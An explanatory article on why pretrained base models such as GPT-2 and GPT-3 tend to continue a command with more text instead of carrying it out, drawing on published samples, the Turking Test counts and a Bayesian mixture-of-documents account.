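# Why base language models continue a command instead of obeying it

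## What a base model does with a prompt

In an example from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the language model GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, and it wrote more requests of the same kind. GPT-3 is a base model, meaning that it has been pretrained but not trained to act as an assistant. In pretraining, the long first stage, a model learns only to predict the next piece of text. GPT-3 extended the request, as it does any text. The text a user supplies is called the prompt, and the text the model adds is called the continuation.

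Three models from OpenAI, the company behind GPT-3, come up throughout:

- February 2019: OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. OpenAI at first released only a much smaller version.
- May 2020: Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, described GPT-3, a base model with nearly the same architecture and 175 billion parameters. Customers used it through an API, a paid interface to the model on OpenAI's machines.
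- January 2022: OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on that interface. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, explain how they produced it from GPT-3 by instruction tuning, that is, by further training that teaches a model to answer commands.

### Tokens and the pretraining corpus

Language models of this family work on tokens, short strings that serve as the units of text. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) built GPT-2's list of tokens with byte pair encoding. This procedure starts with the 256 possible values of a byte, finds the pair of neighbouring units that appears most often in a body of text, adds the merged pair to the list as a new unit, and repeats. After 50,000 merges, and with one special symbol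 that marks the end of a document, GPT-2's list has 50,257 entries. The researchers barred most merges between letters and punctuation because the procedure otherwise wasted entries on variants such as "dog." and "dog!".

Since any string of characters can be encoded as bytes, a model whose vocabulary includes every byte can assign a probability to any text. A command, a recipe and half a line of code all reach the model as sequences of tokens from the same vocabulary.

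The pretraining corpus is the large body of text, mostly web pages, from which the model learns. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected the pages behind 45 million links posted on the forum site Reddit up to December 2017. It used only links with a score of at least 3 from other users, a rough sign that someone had found the page worth reading. Removing duplicates and all Wikipedia pages left slightly over 8 million documents, about 40 GB of text. This dataset, called WebText, contains the linked pages but not the Reddit threads.

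GPT-3's corpus was larger and more mixed. Brown and colleagues report that a filtered version of Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages) supplied 60% of the training examples, a second edition of WebText 22%, two collections of books 8% each, and English Wikipedia 3%. The second edition of WebText added Reddit links from January to October 2018, according to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The training shares were not proportional to the sizes of the collections. Common Crawl held 410 billion tokens and the new WebText only 19 billion, but over 300 billion tokens of training, the model went through WebText nearly three times and saw less than half of Common Crawl. OpenAI accepted the repetition in exchange for better text.

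None of these collections is a set of commands paired with answers. Radford and colleagues considered dialogue as a source from which a model might learn tasks, but worried that it was too restrictive when the internet held so much text that could be collected without conversation. They speculated that a large enough model would learn tasks from any writing that demonstrated them, such as a news story that quotes a French phrase and then translates it.

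### The next-token objective

In pretraining, the model takes a stretch of text from the corpus and, at every position, gives each token on its list a probability of coming next. The document itself supplies the correct answer. As Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, puts it in its description of GPT-2, the targets are simply the input sequence shifted by one token, so nobody has to label anything. The penalty, or loss, at one position is

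−log p(next token | preceding tokens)

where the next token is the one that really follows. With natural logarithms, a model that gave the right token a probability of 0.5 incurs a loss of 0.69, and a model that gave it 0.01 incurs a loss of 4.6. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average of this quantity over the corpus as small as possible. Because the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, a small average loss amounts to a high probability for the corpus as a whole.

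Suppose that the words "She poured a cup of" occur many times in the corpus, followed by "tea" in 50% of cases, "coffee" in 40% and "water" in 10%. A model that gives the three words exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 0.94 at this position. If it instead put 0.9 on "tea" and 0.05 on each of the others, its average loss would be 1.55. With this loss, matching the frequencies in the corpus always gives the lowest average. The objective therefore pushes the model to continue text in the same ways as the corpus, and in the same proportions. It does not measure whether "tea" would be useful to a particular reader.

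Researchers usually measure how well a language model predicts text by its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. Perplexity is in effect the number of equally probable words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. On the Penn Treebank, a standard test collection, it fell from 35.8 for GPT-2 to 20.5 for GPT-3, a big improvement. Brown and colleagues also found that scores on tests with an instruction and no worked examples rose steadily with model size. Yet Ouyang and colleagues open their paper by saying that larger models are not inherently better at following a user's intent. They attribute this to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following instructions helpfully and safely.

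### Choosing each token

Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed. To produce text, a program runs the model on the prompt, gets a probability for every possible next token, picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Each added token becomes part of the context, just like the words the user typed.

The program can pick the next token in several ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. After "She poured a cup of", greedy decoding writes "tea" every time, while sampling writes "tea" in about 50 runs out of 100, "coffee" in 40 and "water" in 10. A common compromise, top-k sampling, draws only from the k most probable tokens. With k = 2, "water" is excluded, and sampling writes "tea" about 56% of the time and "coffee" about 44%.

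Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text because it looks only one step ahead. Suppose "tea" has a probability of 0.5 and "coffee" 0.4, and the most likely next word has a probability of 0.3 after "tea" and 0.9 after "coffee". Greedy decoding picks "tea", though the two-word continuation has a probability of 0.15 through "tea" and 0.36 through "coffee". Beam search reduces this problem by carrying several partial texts forward at once. Brown and colleagues used it with four partial texts when GPT-3 had to write out an answer freely.

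*Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) describes how greedy decoding and beam search tend to produce degenerate text in open-ended writing. Many researchers suspect that the training objective causes this. When Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 on summarization, they used top-k sampling with k = 2, which gave less repetition than greedy decoding. OpenAI also used top-k sampling for the GPT-2 samples in its announcement, and had not yet explored alternatives such as beam search. It picked those samples by hand and said that getting a good one took a few tries.

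The decoding method affects whether a base model appears to obey a command. Suppose that, after some command, the model gives a probability of 0.3 to the first word of an answer and 0.4 to the first word of another command. Greedy decoding will never produce the answer, while sampling will begin it in roughly three runs out of ten. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) chose greedy decoding in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* to see when a proper response is the locally most likely continuation. That is a sensible test, but a model that fails it may still give the response a non-negligible probability. A single sampled output also gives little information about how often the model would answer.

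### The end-of-text token

GPT-2's vocabulary has one special symbol, the end-of-text token, which marks where a document ends. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on stretches of 2,048 tokens and, because many documents are shorter than that, packed several into one stretch with an end-of-text token between them. The model could learn from this that the text before the token has no bearing on the text after it. It also learned to predict the token where documents tend to end. During generation, the program stops the output when the model produces this token. Otherwise, the output continues until it reaches the length limit set by the user.

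A base model often keeps writing after it has given a complete answer, and some rough arithmetic on WebText suggests why. Forty gigabytes spread over 8 million documents comes to about 5,000 bytes each, perhaps 800 words or forty sentences of English. Each document has one end, so on average about one sentence in forty is the last in its document. The model predicts endings much better than this average because it can use the context, and a sentence that reads like a sign-off makes an ending more probable. But a sentence that completes an answer need not look like the end of a page. On most pages more text follows such a sentence, so the model has learned to continue.

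When Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2, they had to decide where its answers ended. For translations, they kept the first sentence the model generated and discarded the rest. For summaries, they let it generate 100 tokens and kept the first three sentences. Hewitt and colleagues later dealt with the same difficulty when they wrote three simple rules by hand to make a base model respond to instructions. One of the rules slowly raised the probability of ending the output as it grew longer.

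### Text with no sender

The LAMBADA test, in which a model must supply the last word of a passage, is a small example of how a prompt can leave out information about the task. GPT-2 got 52.66% of the words right. Radford and colleagues found that most of its errors were valid continuations of the sentence but could not be its final word. When they filtered out stop words (very common words such as "the" and "and", which seldom end a sentence), accuracy rose to 63.24%. The testers knew that the missing word was the last one, but the passage they gave the model did not include that fact. Brown and colleagues likewise explain that a standard language model has no way of knowing this.

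The person who types a command into a base model knows who is asking and that the model should answer, but the model receives only a sequence of tokens. Nothing in the input marks the sentence as a request to the model. The same words could have come from a worksheet, a character in a novel or a list of essay titles, and in pretraining the model met all these kinds of text in the same form. An imperative does suggest that somebody wants something from somebody, but the model can use that only as it uses any other feature of the text, to predict what comes next. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 called the model "chameleon-like" because it adapts to the style and content of the text it starts from.

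Even a perfect predictor of web text would not reliably obey a command typed alone, because it would have to allow for all the pages on which something other than the answer follows. Radford and colleagues do give an argument that a good enough predictor could carry out tasks. A translation exercise can be written as a single sequence: the instruction to translate, the English text, then the French. Training a system to translate means scoring it only on the French, while training a language model means scoring it on the whole sequence, so a language model that predicted such sequences perfectly would also translate perfectly. The argument is sound and helps explain why base models can do tasks at all, but it assumes sequences in which the answer follows the instruction. They also call the setting a toy one and report that learning in it was much slower than with explicit supervision.

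Assistants of the present kind avoid the ambiguity with a chat template, a fixed set of markers around each turn. The template that Hewitt and colleagues use has four lines:

1. a token for the start of the sequence, then a marker that opens the user's turn
2. the instruction
3. a marker that opens the assistant's turn
4. the response, then a token for the end of the sequence

The program fills in the first three lines and the model writes the fourth. The markers show who wrote which words, which a bare prompt does not, and the closing token marks the end of the response. The markers have this effect only because the model was trained on text in that format. When Hewitt and colleagues replaced the user and assistant labels with meaningless letters, their conclusions did not change, so the effect cannot depend on what the labels mean in English. The training loss has the same form as in pretraining,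 −log p, but is averaged over the responses alone and conditioned on the instructions.

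## What GPT-2 and GPT-3 wrote when given commands

Customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain commands, so Ouyang and colleagues had to ask their contractors to write the first ones for their training data. That may be one reason there is little evidence of how these base models responded to commands. For GPT-3, the evidence is mainly one example in OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, a dozen samples that Ouyang and colleagues printed beside InstructGPT's, and a remark in a talk. For GPT-2, there is an experiment that reports counts.

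When GPT-2 and GPT-3 did not simply obey a command, their outputs fell into five kinds: more commands, more of the material the user supplied, a different sort of page (such as an exam paper or a forum post), an answer followed by more text, and text unrelated to the prompt. The published samples include no clear case of unrelated text from GPT-3 and only a doubtful one from GPT-2.

The GPT-3 samples come from twelve prompts. Ouyang and colleagues picked seven of these to illustrate some behaviour, usually one of InstructGPT's, such as following instructions in French. They chose the other five, from a set of 15 prompts written by their contractors, to show a range of tasks. They did not select among the outputs in either case. They sampled GPT-3 at a temperature of 0.7. At temperature T, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1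 before it draws a token. With T = 0.7, sampling after "She poured a cup of" would write "tea" in about 55 runs out of 100, "coffee" in 40 and "water" in 5, instead of 50, 40 and 10 with T = 1. The researchers used the lower temperature because GPT-3 performs poorly at high ones, so the conditions were fairly favourable to it.

### More commands

OpenAI gave GPT-3 the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." The published output is four new commands to explain something to a six-year-old, covering the theory of gravity, the theory of relativity, the big bang theory and evolution. It is a rather good continuation, since the verb and the audience stay the same and only the scientific topic changes. InstructGPT, given the same prompt, wrote one sentence about people who went to the moon and sent pictures back to earth. OpenAI published a single output from each model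 and did not report how often GPT-3 responded this way.

GPT-3 did the same in two other languages. One prompt that Ouyang and colleagues picked is a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments in French, about a child who ends up inside a story about the gods, a young man's adventure in a distant age, and a schoolchild whose imaginary friend lets him travel through time.

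With the Swedish version of the prompt, GPT-3 drifted further. Its first line is an instruction to describe how "he" settles into life there, which could still refer to the frog. The next lines are questions about whether the reader regrets anything, what their future wife should look like, and what name they would choose in place of their own. These lines no longer mention the frog or Greece, but the text still reads like a list of writing exercises. Ouyang and colleagues report that GPT-3 rarely follows instructions in other languages or about code unless the user prompts it carefully, though they did not measure this.

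One of the contractors' prompts defined the word "serendipity" and ended with "Use the word in a sentence." GPT-3 wrote three more definitions of serendipity and put the same instruction after each. The result resembles a vocabulary worksheet in which every exercise is about the same word. The new definitions are also worse than the one in the prompt, since two of them define serendipity as finding something good in something bad.

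Questions can lead to the same pattern. When the prompt asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 wrote a quotation mark and then four more quoted questions, about how to get out of paying for a car, get away with murder, win back an ex-girlfriend, and win back a wife. The first quotation mark makes sense if the prompt was an entry in a list of quoted questions and still needed closing.

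In *State of GPT*, a 2023 talk at a Microsoft conference, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and a founding member of OpenAI, said that base models are not assistants. If you tell one to write a poem about bread and cheese, he said, it "will answer questions with more questions". His slide said only that they often do this. He gave no figures, and the example does not quite fit the description, because a request for a poem is not a question. He still preferred a base model for one task he mentioned, which was producing more items like those in a list. He gave one seven Pokémon names, and it wrote many more, all invented as far as he could tell. Continuing the list was the right response because the user wanted more items of the same kind.

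### More of the supplied material

When a command came with a text to work on, GPT-3 sometimes continued the text. One contractor supplied a three-paragraph news article about American unemployment claims and asked for two bullet points, one on a positive trend in the job market and one on a negative trend, with exact rules for punctuation and capitals. GPT-3 wrote three more paragraphs of news and no bullet points. The new paragraphs included statistics on long-term unemployment and a quotation attributed to a former Federal Reserve economist, none of which came from the article.

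Another contractor asked for a shopping list from a recipe for stuffed zucchini. The recipe stopped after the last of the cheese was added on top. GPT-3 finished it sensibly with one sentence telling the cook to bake the dish at 350° for 20 to 25 minutes, but didn't write the list. InstructGPT also began with a baking step before listing the ingredients, so instruction tuning had not completely removed the tendency to continue the text.

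Both prompts put the command first and the material after it, so GPT-3's text directly follows an article or a recipe that could easily go on. In a prompt from the same set that GPT-3 did obey, a long obituary comes first and the questions about it come last. Three prompts are too few to show that the order made the difference, but moving the command would be an easy way to test this.

### Exam papers, question-and-answer pages and forum posts

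Sometimes GPT-3 responded to a question with the kind of text that might surround it on a page. One prompt asks what purpose the list C serves in a short program that computes binomial coefficients (the number of ways to choose r things from n), and then gives the program. GPT-3 wrote four options, labeled A to D, that look quite like part of a multiple-choice test. Each option says that C stores one particular element of itself. None is a good answer, and GPT-3 did not choose among them.

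Ouyang and colleagues report that GPT-3 answers this question about half the time, so the printed output is typical, but an answer is about as likely. They give no rate for the other samples, whose outputs may vary similarly. The four options alone might suggest that GPT-3 could not read the program or did not register the question, but the fact that it answers about half the time counts against both explanations.

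GPT-3 also wrote in the format of a question-and-answer page. Given the nonsense question "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?", it wrote a different question, about what one can learn from socks, and an answer about tasting the essence of enlightenment. It then wrote another question and an answer involving smelly feet. Part of this answers the prompt, since it explains in a mock-spiritual tone what eating socks is supposed to do. Ouyang and colleagues caution that the sample does not fully reflect how well GPT-3 answers questions, because they did not give it a prompt designed for that.

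The closest thing to a forum reply came from a prompt beginning with "ELI5", short for "explain like I'm five", which users of a Reddit forum put on requests for simple explanations. The user asked what causes the "anxiety lump" that people feel in the chest under stress. GPT-3 began with the word "ANSWER" and a first-person promise to give a full reply without too much detail. A little later, it wrote that the goal of "this article" was to help the reader get rid of the lump. The rest is a health page, with headings and a long list of possible causes such as lack of sleep and money problems. None of the samples shows a full forum thread, with several users replying to one another or complaining about the question.

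### Answers, and what came after them

One prompt gave GPT-3 an obituary of Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, followed by three numbered questions about it. GPT-3 complied, giving three numbered answers and then stopping, though the answers varied in quality. It said that Chief Justice Roberts announced the death, but the article said the Supreme Court did. It copied Ginsburg's last statement correctly. Its third answer, on why her death would matter so much, mentioned the vacancy on the court but left out the loss of the liberal wing's leader. In another sample GPT-3 also complied, directly answering a question about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, but it claimed that a pumpkin is a strong magnet.

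More often, an answer came with further text. One prompt asks for a description of what a piece of code does and how it works, and ends with "Description:". GPT-3 correctly identified the code as a prime sieve, a method for finding prime numbers by crossing out multiples. Then it wrote the heading "Solution" and began to go through the program line by line, as a programming tutorial would. This second part could count as the requested explanation of how the code works, but it ends with the false claim that the square-root function returns the largest prime up to a given number. The anxiety reply also runs on, for so long that Ouyang and colleagues cut it short.

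On the five prompts from the contractors' set, GPT-3 attempted the task twice (the obituary and the anxiety lump), continued the supplied text twice, and wrote more exercises once. These are the closest thing to an unselected sample of GPT-3's outputs, but there are only five. Ouyang and colleagues also had contractors judge whether many more outputs attempted the correct instruction, and GPT-3's failed to do so more often than InstructGPT's. Those ratings combine several model sizes and do not classify the failures by what GPT-3 wrote instead.

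### The Turking Test

*The Turking Test* (Efrat and Levy, 2020) sorts GPT-2's failures by kind. The name refers to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Researchers had used workers on the site to build three well-known datasets, and Efrat and Levy tested whether the full-size GPT-2 could do the same job when given instructions based on those the workers had received. They then tried much simpler commands. They had applied for access to GPT-3 in June 2020 and were still waiting when they wrote the paper, so their counts cover only GPT-2.

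The three crowdwork tasks were these:

- **SNLI**: from the caption of a photo, write one sentence that is definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that is definitely false.
- **SQuAD**: write questions about a paragraph from Wikipedia that a phrase in the paragraph can answer.
- **NewsQA**: write questions about the highlights of a news article.

For each task, the researchers chose 100 captions, paragraphs or sets of highlights that human workers had found easy, and sampled five outputs for each, or 500 per task. They used nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. Ten college graduates then judged whether the outputs followed the instructions. On a sample of outputs, the judges agreed 98% of the time.

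Efrat and Levy's evaluation favoured the model at almost every point. They tried several wordings of each instruction on a few cases and kept the one that worked best. They accepted a correct answer at the start of an output, even after an introductory phrase, and ignored whatever followed it. They tried both greedy decoding and nucleus sampling and reported whichever scored higher. For SNLI, the model did not have to say which sentence was true and which was false. For SQuAD, it only had to write three questions, whereas the original workers wrote up to five and also marked the answers.

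They also adapted the instructions to plain text. The original workers filled in a web form, with a box where each question should go. Efrat and Levy replaced these visual cues with written ones, such as a final line telling the reader to write questions about the highlights. Without the written cues, GPT-2 scored 0% on all three crowdwork tasks. Even with them, it scored very little:

| Task | Correct outputs |
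|---|---|
| SNLI: three sentences from a caption | 0.4% |
| SQuAD: questions about a paragraph | 0.2% |
| NewsQA: questions about highlights | 4.2% |
| List all the nouns in a sentence | 9.0% |
| List the nouns that meet a condition | 3.5% |
| Write the nth word of a sentence | 2.0% |
| Write the nth letter of a sentence | 1.3% |

Out of 500 outputs, two were correct for SNLI, one for SQuAD and 21 for NewsQA. The instructions for both NewsQA and SNLI included a worked example, so that may not explain the higher NewsQA score. Efrat and Levy suspect that NewsQA is easier because it accepts any reasonable question on the topic, whereas a SQuAD question must have its answer in the paragraph.

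Under a looser test, called form consistency, an output passes if it would have been correct for some other caption, paragraph or set of highlights. For a caption about five children playing a video game, GPT-2 wrote three sentences about a man who was walking or sitting on a bench. These don't fit the children, but they would be acceptable for a caption about a man in a hat out walking. In samples of 50 outputs per task, 12% passed for SNLI, 6% for SQuAD and 22% for NewsQA, so the great majority did not even have the form that the instructions called for.

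### What GPT-2 wrote instead

Efrat and Levy read 150 outputs from each crowdwork task and described the recurring mistakes. GPT-2 continued the supplied material in 24% of the NewsQA outputs and 17% of the SNLI outputs, but in only 3% of the SQuAD outputs. In one case, it wrote more highlights about an anatomy app when it should have asked questions about the ones given. Efrat and Levy note that this mistake is more common when the material is short, and SQuAD's paragraphs are much longer than SNLI's captions.

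GPT-2 continued the instructions in 19% of the SNLI outputs. After a caption about a young man playing a racing game, it wrote an instruction to check whether the caption reveals what the dog is doing, and then began a new example. The dog came from the worked example in the prompt, which is about two dogs in a field. GPT-3's extra commands were a similar continuation, but they extended a single sentence rather than a long set of guidelines.

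The errors on SQuAD were different. In 38% of the outputs, GPT-2 wrote questions, as instructed, but none had any real connection with the paragraph. In 23% of all outputs, the questions were so general that they would fit any text, such as whether the passage was well organized. In the remaining 15%, they were about something else.

In one NewsQA example, the highlights describe an auction that included a jacket, song lyrics and a rhinestone-studded glove. GPT-2 generated questions about whether the item fitted Sarah Palin's personality and whether it matched John McCain's image of family values. It had drawn on the worked example earlier in the prompt, which was about Palin and McCain, instead of the highlights. Outputs that drew on the worked example in this way made up 11% of the SNLI sample and 6% of the NewsQA sample, and all of them were wrong.

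GPT-2 also disregarded explicit prohibitions. The NewsQA instructions forbid questions that begin with "why" and most that begin with "how", because their answers are long, but 49% of the outputs contained at least one such question. An output can break this rule and still attempt the task, so this figure doesn't measure how many outputs merely continued the prompt.

### Short commands

The crowdwork prompts are long, and two of them include examples, so the other tasks in the Turking Test are much closer to bare commands. For noun listing, Efrat and Levy asked GPT-2 to list all the nouns in each of 100 quoted sentences from a standard collection. In a harder version, they asked only for nouns that met two conditions, such as plural nouns beginning with a vowel, which gave 689 cases. For the last two tasks, they asked for the word or the letter at a given position in a sentence, with 832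 sentences for each task. They considered these instructions simple enough to carry out with a single line of code.

GPT-2 listed the nouns correctly for 9 of the 100 sentences, mostly short ones. On the position tasks, it did worse than giving the same answer every time. It got 2.0% of the word questions right, while always writing "the" would get 6.4%, and it got 1.3% of the letter questions right, while always writing "e" would get 13.8%.

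Many of the wrong outputs repeated the sentence or the instruction. This happened in 10% of the outputs for noun listing, 30% for noun listing with conditions, 46% for the nth word and 59% for the nth letter. Small changes in the command altered what GPT-2 repeated. The commands for the nth word and the nth letter are almost identical, but in a sample of 50 repetitive outputs from each task, 96% of the letter outputs began with the quoted sentence and none of the word outputs did.

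These percentages partly reflect greedy decoding, which tends to produce repetitive text. Nucleus sampling reduces repetition, but it scored 0% on both noun tasks and did significantly worse than greedy decoding on the position tasks. Efrat and Levy took the frequent repetition as a sign that GPT-2 fails to understand trivial instructions. They left open whether a larger model, or one trained on instructional text, would do better, and whether models need some connection to the world beyond text.

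GPT-2 may have ignored the short commands less often than it got them wrong, because a list that lacks one noun counts as wrong, just like an output that repeats the sentence five times. In plain noun listing, only 19% of the outputs are correct lists or repetitions. Efrat and Levy do not break down the other 81%, which could include many lists with mistakes.

Some of the failures were probably due to inability, most clearly in the letter task. GPT-2 receives tokens, not single letters, so to find the ninth letter of a sentence it would have to know how each token is spelled and count across several of them. A model without that skill would fail even if it treated the text as a command. Efrat and Levy did not test whether GPT-2 could list nouns or find the nth word when worked examples came before the sentence, so their experiment could not separate inability from a failure to treat the text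 as a command.

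## How a command serves as evidence about the document

GPT-3 sometimes responds to a command with more commands or with multiple-choice options. A common explanation is that a base model continues whatever document the prompt seems to come from. A command gives some evidence about that document, but many kinds of documents contain commands, and only some include a response that carries the command out.

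### The mixture formula

Suppose that a model has learned to predict a mixed corpus perfectly. The probability it gives to a continuation then obeys

p(y | x) = Σ_d p(d | x) p(y | x, d)

Here x is the prompt, y is the continuation, which can be a single token or a long text, and d is a kind of document, such as a worksheet or a forum thread. The first factor, p(d | x), is the probability that a document containing the prompt is of kind d. The second factor, p(y | x, d), is the probability that y follows the prompt in a document of that kind. The symbol Σ_d means adding up the product of the two factors over every kind of document.

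By Bayes' rule, p(d | x) is proportional to p(d) × p(x | d), where the prior p(d) is how common documents of kind d are in the corpus and p(x | d) is how probable the prompt x is in such a document. A prompt can therefore make a rare kind of document the most probable one. Suppose news articles were 1,000 times as common as pages of writing prompts, but the sentence about the moon landing were 100,000 times as probable on a page of writing prompts as in a news article. Given that sentence, a page of writing prompts would be 100 times as probable as a news article.

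The formula is a rule of probability and holds however one sorts the documents, so no experiment could refute it. Experiments can test whether a real base model behaves roughly like the perfect predictor. There is some reason to expect this, because a model gets the lowest training loss by matching the frequencies in the corpus. But training improves predictions only on the kinds of text in the corpus, and a model may predict badly after a prompt unlike any of them. A model can behave like the perfect predictor without an internal catalogue of document types.

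### The moon-landing prompt in numbers

A model can write more commands even when an answer is the more probable kind of continuation. For example, suppose that after "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences.", a perfect predictor gives a probability of 0.3 to a list of similar prompts, 0.5 to a request followed by an answer, and 0.2 to anything else. In a list, the next line often starts with the same verb, so "Explain" has a probability of 0.6. An answer could open with "People", "Long", "A", "In" or many other words, none with a probability above 0.1.

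The list alone gives "Explain" a probability of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The answer documents give the best opening word of an answer at most 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the remaining documents are too varied to make up the difference. Greedy decoding therefore writes "Explain" and extends the list, although the document is more likely to be an answer than a list. Sampling from the same probabilities would begin an answer in about half of all runs. At the temperature of 0.7 that Ouyang and colleagues used, sampling would pick "Explain" somewhat more often.

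Searching for the most probable whole text would not help either, because a new command can copy nearly all of the old one and change only the topic. If the topic had a probability of 0.01 and the other words after "Explain" a combined probability of 0.5, the new command would have a probability of 0.18 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0009. A 25-word answer, with each word at a probability of 0.3, would have a probability below one in a trillion. Answers have a total probability of 0.5 only because there are so many of them.

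### How one word settles the rest

Every word the model writes becomes further evidence about the document. Suppose "Explain" has a probability of 0.005 as the next word in an answer document and 0.02 in the remaining documents. Once the model has written it, the probabilities of the three kinds change as follows:

| Kind of document | Before "Explain" | Probability of "Explain" | Product | After "Explain" |
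|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of similar prompts | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 96.5% |
| Request followed by an answer | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 1.3% |
| Anything else | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 2.1% |

The last column is each product divided by the sum of all three, 0.1865. A single word has raised the probability that the document is a list from 30% to about 97%. If the rest of the new command is ten times as probable in a list as elsewhere, that probability reaches 99.6% by the end of the line, and the output then stays a list. GPT-3's four extra commands, all in the same form, fit this pattern.

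A sampled word can likewise make the model more likely to continue with an answer. Suppose the model samples "People", which has a probability of 0.05 in answer documents, 0.001 in lists and 0.01 elsewhere. The probability that the text is an answer document then rises from 50% to about 92%.

With ordinary sampling, this feedback does not make a perfect predictor write more lists than it should. In about 19% of runs the next word is "Explain", and the probability of a list rises to about 97%. In the other runs it falls to about 15% on average, and the average over all runs is still exactly 30%. This is the martingale property, which holds that a perfect predictor's expected probability after the next observation equals its present probability. Greedy decoding does not preserve this average because it takes the same branch every time.

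### Prompts as questions about likely text

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, explains the idea by restating what a user asks of a bare model. Someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is, in an important sense, asking which words are most likely to follow that sequence in the vast public body of English text, not who that person was. "Neil Armstrong" is a good reply to that question. Similarly, the model can complete a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed, and Frodo being fictional makes no difference to the prediction.

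Shanahan applies this to a bare question, "What country is to the south of Rwanda?" Text in which "Burundi is to the south of Rwanda" immediately follows the question may not be very likely. He thinks a script, in which one named character asks and another replies, is likelier because the corpus contains many plays and film scripts. Few kinds of document put a question and its answer side by side without marking a change of speaker. This is a plausible guess about the corpus, but Shanahan did not measure it.

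In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan rejects some readers' view that his earlier paper meant language models are nothing more than sequence predictors. He says he prefers to ask how people should use words. Strictly speaking, he writes, a large language model does nothing until it becomes part of a larger system such as a chatbot. On this usage, it is misleading to say that a base model ignores or refuses a command, since only a larger system does anything with it.

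A related view describes the base model as a simulator. The model has learned general regularities in how text unfolds, and it simulates the people and web pages that appear in its output. A bare command doesn't specify who will speak next, so the next speaker could be a helpful expert or the person who wrote the command, who has more commands to write. In a recent version of this view, *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. According to Anthropic, the AI company that published the proposal, a model can serve as a rudimentary assistant straight after pretraining if the request is in the user's turn of a dialogue and the model completes the assistant's turn.

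For bare commands, the simulator view makes the same predictions as the mixture formula. The speaker becomes one of the features that distinguish kinds of documents, and a dialogue layout works because it makes documents containing replies much more probable.

### Tests in artificial settings

The best theoretical support comes from research on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula, with a hidden "concept" in place of the kind of document. Each concept in the paper is a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states with fixed probabilities and emits tokens along the way. To produce a document, one draws a concept at random and runs its process.

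"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" gives the example of a prompt that contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". Ordinary biographies don't jump from person to person like this, but short ones usually go from a name to a nationality. A model that infers this concept from the examples will continue with "Polish".

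Xie and colleagues proved that as the prompt gains examples, the weight of each wrong concept relative to the right one shrinks exponentially toward zero. The proof assumes that the model fits the pretraining distribution exactly and that this distribution includes the right concept. It also assumes that each example adds more information about the concept than the prompt's unnatural format removes. To test this, they trained two kinds of neural network on a small synthetic dataset, and both learned from examples in the prompt. By altering the dataset, they found that the hidden concepts were crucial to this ability.

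A bare command has no examples, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the wrong kinds of document to become improbable. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a prompt's dominated inferred task as the most probable task given the prompt. The prompt's ambiguity is lower when more of the probability is on that task. In the moon-landing example, the most probable kind of document is the request with an answer, but its probability is only 0.5. With that much ambiguity, the most probable task may not determine the most probable next word.

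More recent tests have mixed implications. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes experiments in which Agarwal, Dalal and Misra compared small Transformers (the kind of network behind GPT-2 and GPT-3) with exact Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks. It concludes that a trained model can approximate Bayesian prediction in these tasks, but warns that Xie and colleagues did not prove this for arbitrary prompts in natural language. But *AutoElicit* (2024) reports that researchers have found evidence that large language models violate the martingale property, and that they argue from this that in-context learning is not Bayesian. If so, sampling from a real model could drift toward one kind of document more often than the formula allows.

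None of these experiments measured how a full-sized base model divides its probability among kinds of document after a bare command.

### The repetition rival

A simpler explanation is pattern repetition. Language models tend to repeat patterns in their context, whatever the text is, so a model that continues a command with a similar one could be doing only that, without inferring anything about the document.

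Researchers understand part of the mechanism. A Transformer contains many attention heads, components that carry information forward from earlier tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates copying with the sequence A B C A B. A head in an early layer adds to each token some information about the token before it, so C carries information about B. At the second B, an induction head in a later layer uses this information to locate C and makes C more probable as the next token. In small attention-only models, experiments that disable heads show that induction heads support in-context learning. The mechanism in larger models is more complicated.

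Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how strongly a model repeats itself. They trained a 750-million-parameter network on a standard corpus, Wikitext-103, and gave it sentences repeated up to 100 times. On a sentence's second occurrence, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than on the first. The probabilities rose with further repeats and then levelled off, which the researchers call a self-reinforcement effect. Yet only 0.02% of sentences in the corpus repeat consecutively, so the loops seem to depart from the training text.

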